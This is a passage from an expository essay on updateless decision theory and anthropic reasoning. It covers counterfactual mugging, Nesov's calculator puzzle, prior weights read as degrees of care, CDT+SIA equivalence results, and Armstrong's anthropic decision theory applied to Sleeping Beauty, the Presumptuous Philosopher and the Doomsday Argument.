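Suppose an insurer can predict how each customer would respond to the alarm, and in years when the alarm stays silent, it charges an extra 10 units to those who would have acted on it. The silent worlds have a total weight of 0.9415, so the charge lowers the expected value of the policy of acting on the alarm by 9.415, from 8.505 to −0.91. The agent now does better to ignore the alarm. Yet a customer who has heard the alarm knows that the charge will not apply this year, so after updating, acting still has an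 expected gain of 145.4. The case has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, with the insurer in place of Omega.

In another version of the example, there is no insurer, and a fault makes the alarm sound 20 times in each safe world where it sounds at all. The agent forgets each occasion before the next, and each response costs 10 units. In the dangerous worlds the alarm still sounds once. Acting contributes 9 in the dangerous worlds, as before, but costs 0.0495 × 20 × 10, or 9.9, in the safe ones, so the policy of acting is worth −0.9. An agent that keeps its probability of 2/13 for the danger and judges each response by itself will still act every time.

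In this example, each world affects the choice in proportion to its decision weight, which is the product of its prior weight, the number of linked decisions in it and the effect of each decision. A world with a small prior weight can still dominate the choice if it contains many linked decisions or if each has a very large effect. In extreme cases this leads to the problem called Pascal's mugging.

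The insurer example also raises a doubt about the formula itself. One standard argument for maximising expected utility uses the independence axiom: if you prefer N to P, you should also prefer an even chance of N or M to an even chance of P or M. Let N be keeping your money when the alarm sounds, P be spending it, and M be what happens when the alarm stays silent. The axiom does not apply if M changes with your choice between N and P. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who has written widely on updateless agents, went further, arguing that the case for the axiom assumes an agent stops caring about worlds its observations have ruled out. Anyone who gives up updating therefore loses a reason to maximise expected utility at all. On his view, an agent could choose among policies by any complete ranking of the lotteries they lead to. His objection still allows agents to choose policies, but the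 stake of an event, as defined here, depends on the expected utility sum he questions.

### Nesov's calculator

In early 2011, Vladimir Nesov posed another puzzle, which separates what an agent knows from where it may use that knowledge. On a test, you must say whether Q, a complicated formula that yields a whole number, is even. You have no prior reason to favour either answer and cannot work it out by hand. Your old calculator gives the right answer 99% of the time, and its errors are random. It shows "even", so you are 99% sure that Q is even, and you write "even" as your answer.

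Omega then appears and asks you to consider the case in which the calculator showed "odd" for the same formula. Omega will write whatever answer you choose on the test sheet in that case. Q is the same number in both cases, and you are 99% sure it is even. Should you tell Omega to write "even"?

Ex ante, four combinations are possible:

| Q | Calculator shows | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|
| Even | "even" | 0.495 |
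| Odd | "even" | 0.005 |
| Odd | "odd" | 0.495 |
| Even | "odd" | 0.005 |

Your instruction to Omega takes effect only in the last two rows, where Q is nearly always odd. The policy produces a correct test sheet with probability 0.99 if you tell Omega to write "odd", but only 0.5 if you tell it to write "even". Your 99% confidence is therefore a good basis for filling in your own sheet, but a very bad one for deciding what Omega should write on the other.

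Nesov thought this calculation gave the right decision but did not explain the puzzle. Someone who had proved that Q is even would presumably want "even" on every sheet, since the proof does not depend on which world they are in. A calculator reading also seems to give knowledge of a mathematical fact, but that knowledge does not carry over to other worlds. Nesov asked how much of what people treat as logical knowledge is like the calculator reading. A reader replaced the formula with a coin in a box and the calculator with an unreliable scanner, and asked whether anything had changed. Nesov thought nothing had, which suggests that the restriction comes from learning by observation and has little to do with mathematics.

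One reader rejected the figure of 0.5, supposing that Omega visits a world at random and copies its reading onto the sheets in worlds with the other reading. If Q is even, Omega will probably arrive where the calculator shows "even", and copying will correct the few wrong sheets. With probability 0.01 it arrives in one of the worlds showing "odd", and copying makes the correct sheets wrong. The policy of copying therefore gives a correct answer with probability 0.99, the same as leaving the sheets alone. Nesov replied that in his problem Omega appears only where the calculator shows "even". Both calculations are right for the problem each describes. The reader's version adds a possible visit to the "odd" world. The value of a policy depends on what happens in every world where someone would follow it, so the description of a problem has to cover all of those worlds.

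The same reader used an example to warn about refusing to update. An urn contains either 90% red balls and 10% blue, or the reverse, with equal prior probability. You have drawn a red ball and put it back. You may draw again, gaining 1 if the new ball matches the first and losing 2 if it does not. The second draw is worth 0.46 on average, because the colours match 82% of the time. But if you take the red ball as given and still assign each mix a probability of 1/2, you value the draw at −0.5 and decline it.

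The mistake is to treat the red ball as part of the problem without counting how often each urn produces it. The first ball is red with weight 0.45 from the mostly red urn and 0.05 from the mostly blue one. Drawing again has an expected value of 0.7 in the first case and −1.7 in the second, so the red ball has a stake of 0.315 − 0.085, or 0.23. This equals 0.46 times the red ball's prior probability of 1/2, as the formula for the ordinary case requires. A UDT agent does not change the weights of worlds, but it has to include all the worlds in which its decision takes effect, and only those.

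### Prior weights as degrees of care

All these sums require prior weights. For a dam or an urn, the weights can come from past cases. But a UDT agent needs weights for entire possible worlds, fixed before it has any evidence, and it is far from clear what such numbers could mean. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai discussed four answers he had held at various times.

The usual interpretation of probability is that only one possible world is real and that probabilities are beliefs about which one it is. But nobody knows anything about a process that selects one world to be real, so a prior over its results has no basis. If all possible worlds are real, probabilities might be beliefs about which of them you are in. Before making any observation, however, you have no reason to think one more likely than another, and infinitely many worlds cannot all have the same positive weight.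 Or some worlds may be more real than others, which raises the question of what determines how real each one is. Finally, all possible worlds might be real, with the weights measuring how much you care about each.

Dai thought every answer involved something arbitrary. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, yet any particular prior contains information. For example, one can treat a world as the output of a universal computer fed random bits, which makes simpler worlds more probable, but someone must first choose which universal computer to use. Evolution might have built a reasonable prior into human genes, but only by a process resembling Bayesian learning, which needs a prior of its own. Dai leaned towards the fourth answer because he thought arbitrariness was acceptable in values but looked like a defect in beliefs. He acknowledged that this might only reclassify a hard problem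 as one about values, and that nobody might ever solve it.

The philosophy of quantum mechanics has a related proposal. If every outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe, an agent has nothing to be uncertain about, but it can still care about some of its future branches more than others and treat those degrees of caring as probabilities.

Another contributor to LessWrong proposed testing whether you care about a world that may not exist by asking whether you would pay a penny today, unconditionally, to prevent your loved ones from dying in it. For a distant digit of π that nobody has calculated, most people would pay to protect their loved ones in the case where it is even and also in the case where it is odd, although one of these cases is mathematically impossible.

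Garrabrant proposed his own version of the caring interpretation in 2014, though he thought readers would probably show him what was wrong with it. He believed in a multiverse of all mathematical structures but denied that any part of it is more real or more likely than another. He defended this view in a dialogue about creatures living in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that evolves by fixed rules. One speaker hopes the creatures will survive, and still hopes so after learning that nobody will ever run the simulation, because the rules determine their fate anyway. But the speaker cares less after learning that the rules take millions of bits to describe. The speaker doesn't need to believe that simple worlds are more probable, because caring more about them leads to the same preparations as expecting to be in one.

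A reader objected that people matter equally whatever physics they run on. Dai suggested that one could care equally about all programs, written as infinite strings of 0s and 1s. If the first n bits of a string specify a world and the rest make no difference, 1/2ⁿ of all strings produce that world. Simple worlds then get more weight because more strings produce them, without anyone in the other worlds mattering less. This answers the objection about fairness, but the weights are still arbitrary because the number of bits a world takes depends on the programming language, as another reader pointed out.

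The more serious complaint is that the prior becomes a matter of taste. A reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked whether a creationist and a rational atheist would then differ only in taste, and why anyone should not adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, with all the weight on worlds where everything goes as they would like. Dai answered that people cannot pick their weights at will, just as they cannot make themselves happy by changing their utility function to value everything infinitely. He asked whether the reader would really start spending all his money on lottery tickets if shown a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai argued, the reader already cared more about simple, lawful worlds. The reader agreed that this was a good point, but added that he had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and it had failed. That experience cannot fully explain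 why he gives little weight to worlds in which wishing fails until today and works from tomorrow, because those worlds fit his memories equally well.

Dai's reply explains why people do not drift into wishful thinking, but it does not show that someone with different weights is mistaken. In *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, Garrabrant tried to show that his own view allows people who disagree with him to be wrong, although it seemed to imply that they merely care about different futures. People can at least be wrong about what their own weights imply, and Dai regarded actual wishful thinking as an error of this kind, a miscalculation that feels rewarding.

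Other disagreements are harder to explain away. A reader of *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* imagined someone who says that, as a basic value, they care only about universes where God exists, and asked whether this amounts to believing in God with probability 1. It does for the purpose of making choices. The policy utility depends only on the product of each world's weight and utility, so moving a factor from one to the other doesn't change any decision. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.9 and cares equally about both outcomes will accept the same bets as someone who gives heads a probability of 0.5 and cares nine times as much about what happens on heads as on tails. If the person the reader imagined lives in a universe without God, nothing that happens there counts as a loss by that person's own standard.

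A later post, *Probabilities are not the right concept*, draws on Dai and Garrabrant. It starts from the observation that a 10% chance of rain tomorrow does not refer to any tangible fact about the world, then rejects several definitions of probability and looks for something to replace the concept. Dai did not go that far, and in 2014 he was still unsure whether the caring interpretation was right. UDT does not depend on that interpretation, because the calculations are the same whichever of the four answers is correct. But the answer matters when two people disagree about the prior. If prior weights are beliefs, at least one of the two is mistaken, whereas if they are degrees of care, the two may simply want different things, even when they disagree about how much weight to give to worlds where humanity dies out early.

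### What the agent could be thinking

In June 2010 another LessWrong contributor asked what a UDT agent could be thinking when it hands over $100 in counterfactual mugging. It is easy to see why someone who writes the agent's program before the toss, and will receive whatever it earns, wants it to pay. But the agent itself knows that the coin fell tails and that it will get nothing.

The contributor described three ways to understand the agent. It might care about all possible worlds in proportion to their prior weights. It might recognise that only one world is actual and still take satisfaction in the prize in a merely possible one. Or it might be a kind of deontologist, someone who cares about doing the right act whatever its results. In this third case, the agent cares only about the actual world, and only about whether its act there maximises a fixed function that its builder gave it.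 It accepts that the heads world is now impossible. The prior weights in the function no longer represent beliefs, and the agent is content because it did what the function prescribes.

The contributor concluded that nobody can truly mug such an agent. The agent loses $100 but gets the one thing it values. If Omega asked it to give up some of that value instead of money, it could not comply, because whatever it chose would maximise the function.

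One reader objected that any agent fits this description. An agent that always takes the first option on a list could be said to value only taking first options, yet it might still be pleased to find a million dollars in a box. The way an agent chooses may differ from the way it judges outcomes. Another reader thought the first two conceptions differed only in that the agent labels one world "actual" and then ignores the label. The contributor defended the deontologist as a way of making sense of UDT, without claiming to have discovered the agent's real motives. After criticism from Nesov, the contributor also restricted the account to agents whose utilities add up world by world, as in the formula for U(π), because Dai's theory also allows preferences that don't add up this way.

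The objection about the first-option agent is sound. All three conceptions lead to the same choices, so watching the agent choose can never show which is correct. The conceptions matter more to a person deciding whether to follow UDT. Someone who cares about actual consequences, and does not care about the heads world, gets no reason to pay from hearing that a deontologist would be content.

### Recovering the policy from beliefs

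A more conventional agent, which updates, can also make many of UDT's choices if it adopts particular beliefs about where it is. Jessica Taylor, a researcher in decision theory, published a result of this kind in 2016, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. CDT is causal decision theory, and SIA is the self-indication assumption. A memoryless agent acts only on its present observation, and in a Cartesian environment the agent affects the world only through its actions, so nobody reads its code. Piccione and Rubinstein had proved a similar theorem in 1997.

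The absent-minded driver shows why such a result holds. Suppose he continues at each intersection with probability p. At the first intersection, continuing is worth 4 − 3p more than leaving, and he gets there on every trip. At the second, continuing is worth 3 less than leaving, and he gets there on a fraction p of his trips. Multiplying each difference by the expected number of visits and adding gives

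(4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p

This is the slope of the driver's policy utility. SIA divides the expected visits by their total, 1 + p, to get probabilities, and this cannot change the sign of the result. The slope is zero at the best policy, p = 2/3, which is why Aumann, Hart and Perry found that the driver gains nothing by departing from that policy.

The same reasoning applies to the alarm that sounds 20 times in safe worlds. The expected number of soundings is 0.009 in dangerous worlds and 0.99 in safe ones, so under SIA the probability of danger at each sounding is about 0.9%. Acting then has an expected value of about −0.9, so the agent correctly does nothing.

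Customers must doubt their own senses to reach the right answer in the insurer's case. Suppose the insurer makes its predictions by simulating each customer hearing the alarm. A customer who seems to hear the alarm then assigns probability 0.9415 to being one of these simulations, run in a year when the real alarm is silent. Acting loses 10 in that case, so its overall expected value is −0.91, the same as the change in policy utility. Cooper and colleagues note that the method fails if agents assign probability only to being in positions that match what they see. For example, twins in a prisoner's dilemma may reason identically, but if they wear shoes of different colours, each can tell that she is not the other.

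Cooper and colleagues asked whether suitable beliefs always exist. In their main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must choose whether to cooperate by refusing to testify or to defect by testifying. Theodora faces the choice twice, with a drug that stops her from remembering the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so on both occasions. Dorothea receives 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

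F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

The same pattern would result if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times on each occasion, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so under SIA Dorothea has a 1/7 probability of being the real one.

Her policy utility is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², which is greatest at about p = 0.88, where it is roughly 2.19. A causal reasoner with SIA beliefs who expects to follow this policy has no reason to change it. The same is true at p = 0, where the policy utility is about 2.08, and at about p = 0.36, where it is at its minimum of roughly 1.68. Such a reasoner never has reason to change a policy that is optimal ex ante but, as Dai had pointed out, can also have no reason to change a bad one.

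When an agent can make several observations, the test evaluates its response to each one while holding its responses to the others fixed. An agent that always takes $10 in the earlier choice between $10 and $20 therefore passes, just as it could under UDT1.

The beliefs also exist only under certain conditions. A fixed number of simulations can reproduce Theodora's behaviour only if its probabilities can be written as a polynomial in Dorothea's with no negative coefficients. Suppose Dorothea cooperates with probability p and Theodora with probability 4p(1 − p). Theodora is then certain to defect at p = 0 and certain to cooperate at p = 1/2. If she knew only a sample of Dorothea's choices, she would have to defect whenever the sample contained only defections, since that is what she would always see at p = 0. Such a sample is also possible at p = 1/2, so she could not be certain to cooperate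 there.

Where the dependence is continuous, larger samples approximate it more closely, and the best policies for these approximations approach the best policy for the original problem. Where it is also differentiable, Cooper and colleagues can use a rule that needs no simulations. The rule multiplies the expected number of times each party acts by a measure of how strongly that party responds to small changes in the agent's policy. They apply it to a version in which a drug makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2, and Theodora is as likely to cooperate on both occasions as the drugged Dorothea is to cooperate once. Dorothea's best policy is always to cooperate. Exact simulation is impossible because F(p) now contains a square root, but the rule can give her a probability of 1/6 of being herself and 5/6 of being Theodora on one of the two occasions. Cooperating then has an expected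 gain of 1/6 over defecting, so she cooperates.

A dependence is discontinuous if, for instance, a predictor rewards only agents who randomise with a probability of exactly 1/2, so that the slightest change loses the whole reward. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problem with a discontinuous dependence, the only optimal policy fails the causal reasoner's test under every reasonable theory of where one is. They call a theory reasonable if the agent allows for being any exact copy of itself that might exist, believes that its choice makes the copy more likely to choose the same, and gives no probability to situations that cannot arise. They also show that their results can fail if the other parties' random choices are not independent from one occasion to the next.

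Even when suitable beliefs exist, the problem does not determine which ones to hold. Theodora could run a fourth simulation on each occasion and ignore its result. Dorothea's probability of being the real one would then fall from 1/7 to 1/9, but the same policies would pass the test. Since Theodora's behaviour fits either number of simulations, nothing Dorothea knows favours one probability over the other. These probabilities are easier to understand as weights for adding up a policy's effects than as her opinion about who she is.

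## Anthropic decision theory and the Doomsday Argument, 2011–2025

In 2011 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed leaving such probabilities out of the calculation. His anthropic decision theory (ADT) applies updateless reasoning to anthropic problems, in which an agent must consider its own existence or its place among other observers. The revised version, in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2017), uses only what halfers and thirders both accept: the agent's utility function, standard expected utility theory, the fact that identical copies make the same decision, and the non-anthropic probability of each world. An outsider would assign this probability to the world without using the fact of his own existence, and it plays the same role as Dai's prior weight.

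An ADT agent first works out which other decisions are linked to its own. It then chooses as if it controlled all of them, maximising expected utility with the non-anthropic probabilities.

### The price of a coupon

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, toss a fair coin and wake her on Monday. If the coin fell heads, they don't wake her again. If it fell tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers usually ask what probability she should give to heads when she wakes. Armstrong asked how much she should pay, at each waking, for a coupon worth £1 if the coin fell tails.

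She cannot tell the wakings apart, so on tails she either buys twice or not at all. Suppose the price is x pounds, and she is raising money for a cause, so that the profits of the two days add up. Judged on Sunday, buying is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

and she should buy at any price below £2/3. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's wellbeing, has the same limit. An average utilitarian divides the total by the number of people. If she averages only over the Beauties, and counts the Monday and Tuesday ones as two people, two gains of 1 − x are worth no more to her than one. Buying is then worth

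½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

and her limit is £1/2.

A thirder who looked at one coupon at a time would also pay up to £2/3, and a halfer up to £1/2. But both of Armstrong's agents gave the coin a probability of 1/2 throughout and differed only in how they added up the results. Even when someone does hold one of the disputed beliefs, we can't tell which from the price, because a halfer who follows evidential decision theory counts both purchases and pays up to £2/3, the same as a thirder who follows causal decision theory.

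The price Beauty will pay for the coupon depends on her values. One of Armstrong's 2011 posts, *Anthropic decision theory VI*, includes a variant in which the two Beauties on tails are rivals, so that a gain for one is an equal loss to the other. Buying the coupon then costs x on heads and achieves nothing on tails, so she will not pay anything for it and bets as if she were certain of heads.

The most an average utilitarian would pay also depends on whose welfare goes into the average. With one other person in the population, the limit rises from £1/2 to £4/7, and with a hundred others it is about £0.66. Armstrong regarded this as closely analogous to a difficulty with SSA, whose probabilities change with the choice of reference class. People already knew that average utilitarians must decide whom to count, and an arbitrary boundary is easier to accept there than in a rule for what to believe.

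Selfish agents gave him more trouble. He imagined that heads creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, who are identical except for their names, and that tails creates both. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about what happens to Beauty. A psychologically selfish one also ignores Snow White on tails, but on heads she treats whoever exists as herself, since that person has the same mind. Here is what buying the coupon is worth to Beauty:

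| World | Prior weight | Total utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x |

The expected value of buying is 1 − 3x/2 for the total utilitarian, ½ − 3x/4 for the physically selfish Beauty and ½ − x for the psychologically selfish one. The first two therefore stop buying at £2/3, and the third at £1/2.

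These last two results need a stronger assumption than the others. An altruistic Beauty can make a plan on Sunday that every later Beauty will want to carry out, but selfish copies want different things, so Armstrong had to assume that agents who face the same linked decisions with the same utilities choose alike, however the situation came about. He admitted that a causal reasoner could object, and defended the assumption as an agreement that selfish agents would want everyone to keep. He also doubted that selfishness was a stable idea, because an agent able to change its own definition of it would have reason to do so.

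To cover agents who are not identical, Armstrong defined a linking as a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents can reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. Suppose each Beauty has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it at 5p extra. The belief that they will decide alike is self-confirming at prices below £2/3 or more than 5p above it. At prices in between it is not, because an agent who believed it would decide by her own taste, and tastes can differ. Armstrong left out cases where the link is only probable and cases where agents must bargain over the gains. Dai had reached the same limit with agents who run different programs. The limit is serious for any application of the theory to humanity, because people are nothing like copies of one another.

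### A philosopher who bets on a crowded universe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment as an objection to SIA. Physicists have two remaining theories, and the evidence favours neither. One implies that the universe contains a trillion observers, the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run an experiment that will decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the odds a trillion trillion to one in favour of the larger universe. He would keep betting on the larger universe at such odds even after strong experimental evidence against it.

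Some accept the philosopher's conclusion. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, defends SIA and argues that "we should consider biting" this conclusion, meaning accepting it despite its strangeness. Armstrong tried to explain why the philosopher would bet on the larger universe at long odds without being confident that it exists. The case needs more philosophers in the larger universe, because SIA would favour neither universe if each held exactly one. Suppose the smaller universe has one philosopher and the larger has a trillion trillion, all deciding alike. If they are total utilitarians, they count a win in the larger universe a trillion trillion times and a loss in the smaller universe only once. Each should therefore accept the long odds, even while giving each theory a probability of 1/2. The larger universe has a greater decision weight because it contains more linked decisions.

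Armstrong thought this no stranger than other choices dominated by a tiny chance of an enormous gain, though that won't reassure people who find those choices strange too. But the explanation means the philosopher is no longer being presumptuous. If the experiment favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, an altruistic philosopher could report those odds to the physicists and still bet on the larger universe.

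Armstrong argues that a selfish philosopher bets at even odds, since he gains only once if he is right. By the table above, this is true only if he is psychologically selfish. A physically selfish philosopher neither gains nor loses anything in a small universe where the one philosopher is somebody else, so he should accept the same long odds as the altruist. This point, which Armstrong does not mention in his discussion of the case, weakens his suggestion that people find the philosopher absurd because they tacitly imagine him as selfish.

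### Birth rank and extinction

The Doomsday Argument, which Brandon Carter and John Leslie developed, uses SSA to infer that humanity will probably die out soon. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) illustrates the argument by supposing that the total number of humans who ever live will be either 100 billion or 100 trillion. Ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and technology makes you 95% confident of the larger number. You then consider your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births, which is about 60 billion.

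Under SSA, the chance of having this exact rank is 1 in 100 billion if the future is short and 1 in 100 trillion if it is long, so your rank is 1,000 times as likely if the future is short. Your odds of a long future therefore fall from 19:1 to 19:1,000, and the probability of early extinction rises from 5% to 98.1%.

SIA cancels this shift, as it did in the choice between a world of one observer and a world of ten. Your odds of a long future start at 19,000 to 1, learning your rank brings them back to 19 to 1, and extinction keeps its original 5%. A shorter route to this result is to notice that each hypothesis includes exactly one person with your birth rank, so SIA gives neither an advantage. (Followers of SIA do face another pessimistic argument, Katja Grace's, which starts from the absence of visible alien civilisations.)

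An obvious objection is that the earliest humans could have reasoned the same way and would have been wrong. Bostrom, who considers the argument inconclusive, replied on a doomsayer's behalf in an *FAQ* that early humans would indeed have been misled, but that they were in a very untypical position, where probabilistic reasoning fails. The reply is consistent, but it is based on how many people the argument misleads and leaves out the harm their mistake would have done.

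### How an average utilitarian bets on survival

If some ADT agents behave like followers of SSA, some of them should behave as if the Doomsday Argument were sound. Armstrong needed several years to find a good example. In *Anthropic decision theory VI*, he concluded that the argument has no real counterpart in ADT, because selfish agents and average utilitarians do not directly care about extinction and so would not bet to prevent it.

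Armstrong found something similar to the Doomsday Argument in a puzzle of Bostrom's. Adam and Eve have an even chance of leaving either no descendants or 10²⁴ of them. They must choose between a coupon that pays £1 if they stay childless and one that pays £1 if they do not. Selfish people who know that they are Adam and Eve value the two equally. Armstrong then supposed that every human begins life as a rational baby who does not yet know which human it is and can commit its later self to a plan. To such a baby, a plan to take the first coupon if it turns out to be Adam or Eve is worth £1/2. A plan to take the second is worth only £1/(2 + 10²⁴), because if Adam and Eve have descendants, the baby is almost certainly one of them. A baby who commits to a plan using these values, and turns out to be Adam or Eve, will bet as if it were nearly certain to have no descendants. Real people never go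 through such a stage, so a selfish person who knows that she lives early in history has no obvious reason to adopt these odds.

Armstrong (2015), in *Doomsday argument for Anthropic Decision Theory*, looked instead at how agents discount the future. In his model, humanity survives to the next generation with probability p, and while it survives, the number of people who have ever lived grows by a factor of q each generation. Armstrong introduces p as the chance of extinction but uses it in his formulas as the chance of survival. People can consume a resource now for X units of utility or leave it for the next generation, which would get rX from it.

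A total utilitarian compares X with prX and waits if pr is greater than 1. An average utilitarian also divides by population. Let C be the expected value of 1 divided by the total number of people who will ever live. Consuming now is worth XC. If humanity reaches the next generation, the expected value of that fraction falls to C/q, so waiting is worth prXC/q, and an average utilitarian waits only if pr/q is greater than 1. With a 90% chance of survival (p = 0.9) and growth of 10% (q = 1.1), a total utilitarian waits for any return above 11%, while an average utilitarian requires a return above 22%, the same threshold as a total utilitarian who puts the chance of survival at 82%.

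This calculation involves no copies or linked decisions. The extra impatience comes from average utilitarianism alone, and Armstrong concluded that ADT could strengthen or weaken that impatience. If the decisions of agents in different generations are linked, the agents choose one rule for all of them, and the best rule depends on growth and risk across all of history.

By 2017 he had a closer match to the original argument. Armstrong supposed that an event X, with probability p, would ensure humanity's survival, and that an unrelated event Y had the same probability. An agent may take a coupon that pays £1 on X or one that pays £1 on Y. Write ω for the number of people who will ever live if humanity dies out early and Ω for the number if it survives. To an average utilitarian the coupons are worth

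X: p/Ω

Y: p × [p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω]

If p is 1/2 and the populations are 100 billion and 100 trillion, the second coupon is worth about 500 times as much as the first. The X coupon pays only in a world with so many people that £1 hardly changes the average.

Armstrong's *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* (2017) asks what an observer would infer on mistaking this agent for a total utilitarian. From her bets, the observer would deduce that she puts the chance of survival at

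p′ = (p/Ω) / [(1 − p)/ω + p/Ω]

With Mogensen's figures and a 95% chance of survival, this formula gives a p′ of 1.9%, exactly the probability that SSA gave to a long future. The two match because SSA divides each hypothesis's probability by its population when updating on a birth rank, and an average utilitarian divides each reward by the same number. But the average utilitarian still believes that humanity has a 95% chance of surviving, and her bets on anything unrelated to survival look normal.

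The effect on present consumption can be very large. In a later post, *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, Armstrong considers a disaster in ten years that has a 50% chance of ending humanity, and an agent who can consume resources now or in twenty years. A narrowly selfish agent should wait if the later benefit is more than twice as large. An average utilitarian should wait only if it is more than 1 + Ω/ω times as large, which is 1,001 times with the same populations.

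All these agents are choosing how to time their rewards. Spending money to lower the risk of extinction is a different choice, and Armstrong observed that an average utilitarian's decision there depends mostly on whether she expects future people to be happier than average. Suppose, for illustration, that a life is worth 1 unit and that a programme cuts the risk of extinction from 5% to 4% but takes 1 billion units from present people. A total utilitarian expects to gain 999 billion units from the extra lives and supports it. An average utilitarian who expects later lives to be worth 1 as well sees only the loss to present people and opposes it, however likely extinction is. But if she expects later lives to be worth 1.1, she supports it too, because the lower risk raises the expected average by about 0.001 and the loss to present people lowers it by only 0.0004. Someone who believed that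 doom was 98% likely would not behave this way, so average utilitarians resemble doomsayers in how they bet on survival but not in how they decide whether to work for it.

### Betting on doom and expecting it

Armstrong concluded that there is "no actual increased risk", and that an average utilitarian only behaves as though there were. This is true of the agent he described, since the formula for p′ starts from her real estimate of p. It is less clear that he answered the Doomsday Argument. A reader of *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* pointed out that the original argument is about updating on one's birth rank and does not depend on anyone's preference for average or total utility. The reader thought Armstrong had addressed a different subject, namely why someone might bet on doom without believing in it.

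When another reader complained that Armstrong was mixing anthropics with morality, he replied that anthropic probabilities do not mean anything by themselves. An ordinary probability expresses what you expect to see, and you can make this precise by assigning a penalty to wrong predictions. If there are copies of you, you also have to decide whether to add up the penalties for all of them, which leads to SIA, or take the average, which leads to SSA.

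His reply works well for Sleeping Beauty, where there are more wakings than coin tosses and one can count either, but less well for the Doomsday Argument. Suppose the person with birth rank 60 billion states a probability of early extinction, and we score the forecast as Dai scored forecasts about his urn. Exactly one such person exists whether the future is short or long, so counting people with this rank gives the same answer as counting possible histories, and the best forecast is 5%. Dividing the score by the number of people who will ever live would make the best forecast 98%, but someone who simply wants to know the future has no obvious reason to do that. This is a better reason to reject the 98% than anything in ADT. It will not persuade a convinced follower of SSA, who can say that there is only one human history and that imagined repetitions of it have no bearing on what to believe.

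In 2024, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discussed a version of the Doomsday Argument in which humanity's fate depends on one digit of a physical constant that nobody has yet been able to measure. If the digit is even, humanity is doomed. You start out equally confident that it is even or odd. After taking your early birth rank into account, as the argument requires, you become almost certain that it is even. Schwarz called this conclusion seemingly unreasonable.

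Suppose a physicist is about to measure the digit and wants to know what she will see. An ADT agent can tell her which bets to accept, given her values. It will work them out using the non-anthropic probability of 1/2, which is an assumption and does not follow from ADT. Someone who accepts SSA thinks this is the wrong probability to hold after considering one's birth rank. So Armstrong showed that people can choose well without settling the dispute, but when he claims that the risk is no higher, he takes one side of it.

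*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* distinguishes the rule for forming beliefs after an observation from the rule for what to maximise. For an agent who follows updateless evidential decision theory, the choice of anthropic rule for beliefs makes no difference to what it does. It could believe that doom is 98% likely and still act on its prior, although a person would find this combination uncomfortable.

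Philosophy journals seem to have had a similar objection. In comments on his 2017 post, Armstrong said he had submitted the ADT paper to seven of them without success. Some reviewers did not find it important enough, and others wanted probabilities. He conceded that people working on anthropic probability must see him as answering the wrong question and claiming that the right one is meaningless. He later took a milder position, saying in a discussion of *Solving the Doomsday argument* that different anthropic theories are correct answers to different questions. SIA, for instance, corresponds to the question of how many people like you each possible universe contains.

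### Importance as evidence

Mogensen used the numbers above for another purpose. He thought that the Doomsday Argument fails but that a similar argument, based on a person's importance instead of birth rank, succeeds. For each action open to a person, he considered how much each possible result would change the value of human history as a whole, compared with the person making no difference. He then added up the sizes of these changes, whether good or bad, weighted by their probabilities. The person's importance is the largest total for any one action, so someone can be important in this sense without achieving anything.

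Carl Sagan, John Leslie and Derek Parfit all held that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which, if it survives, it will be fairly safe. If they are right, people alive now are extremely important, because even a small change in the risk of extinction affects everyone who might live later. Suppose 10 billion people live during the dangerous period. They make up 10% of all humans who ever live if humanity dies out early, and 0.01% if it goes on to number 100 trillion. Under SSA, then, finding that you are one of these important people favours early extinction by 1,000 to 1, and a 5% prior probability of early extinction again rises to 98.1%.

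Mogensen argued that SIA does not cancel this argument, although it cancelled the original. You know that you are here now, in a spot that exactly one person occupies whether the future is short or long. A random person is 1,000 times more likely to be in that spot if humanity is small, which exactly cancels the advantage that SIA gave to the larger population. Being here now also implies that you were born before anyone who exists only if humanity survives. Learning your exact birth rank then gives you no further evidence, so the original Doomsday Argument fails. But being here now does not imply that you are important, so Mogensen concluded that your importance is new evidence, which SIA can no longer offset.

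The last step looks mistaken on his own figures. Of the first 100 billion people, 10 billion are important whether or not humanity survives. Once you know that you are one of the first 100 billion, you have a 1 in 10 chance of being important on either hypothesis. Learning that you are important is new information, but it doesn't change the odds of extinction. Counting under SIA gives the same result, because 10 billion people are in your position under each hypothesis and the odds stay at 19 to 1. If this is right, the argument is a problem only for people who accept SSA and reject SIA, as the original Doomsday Argument was.

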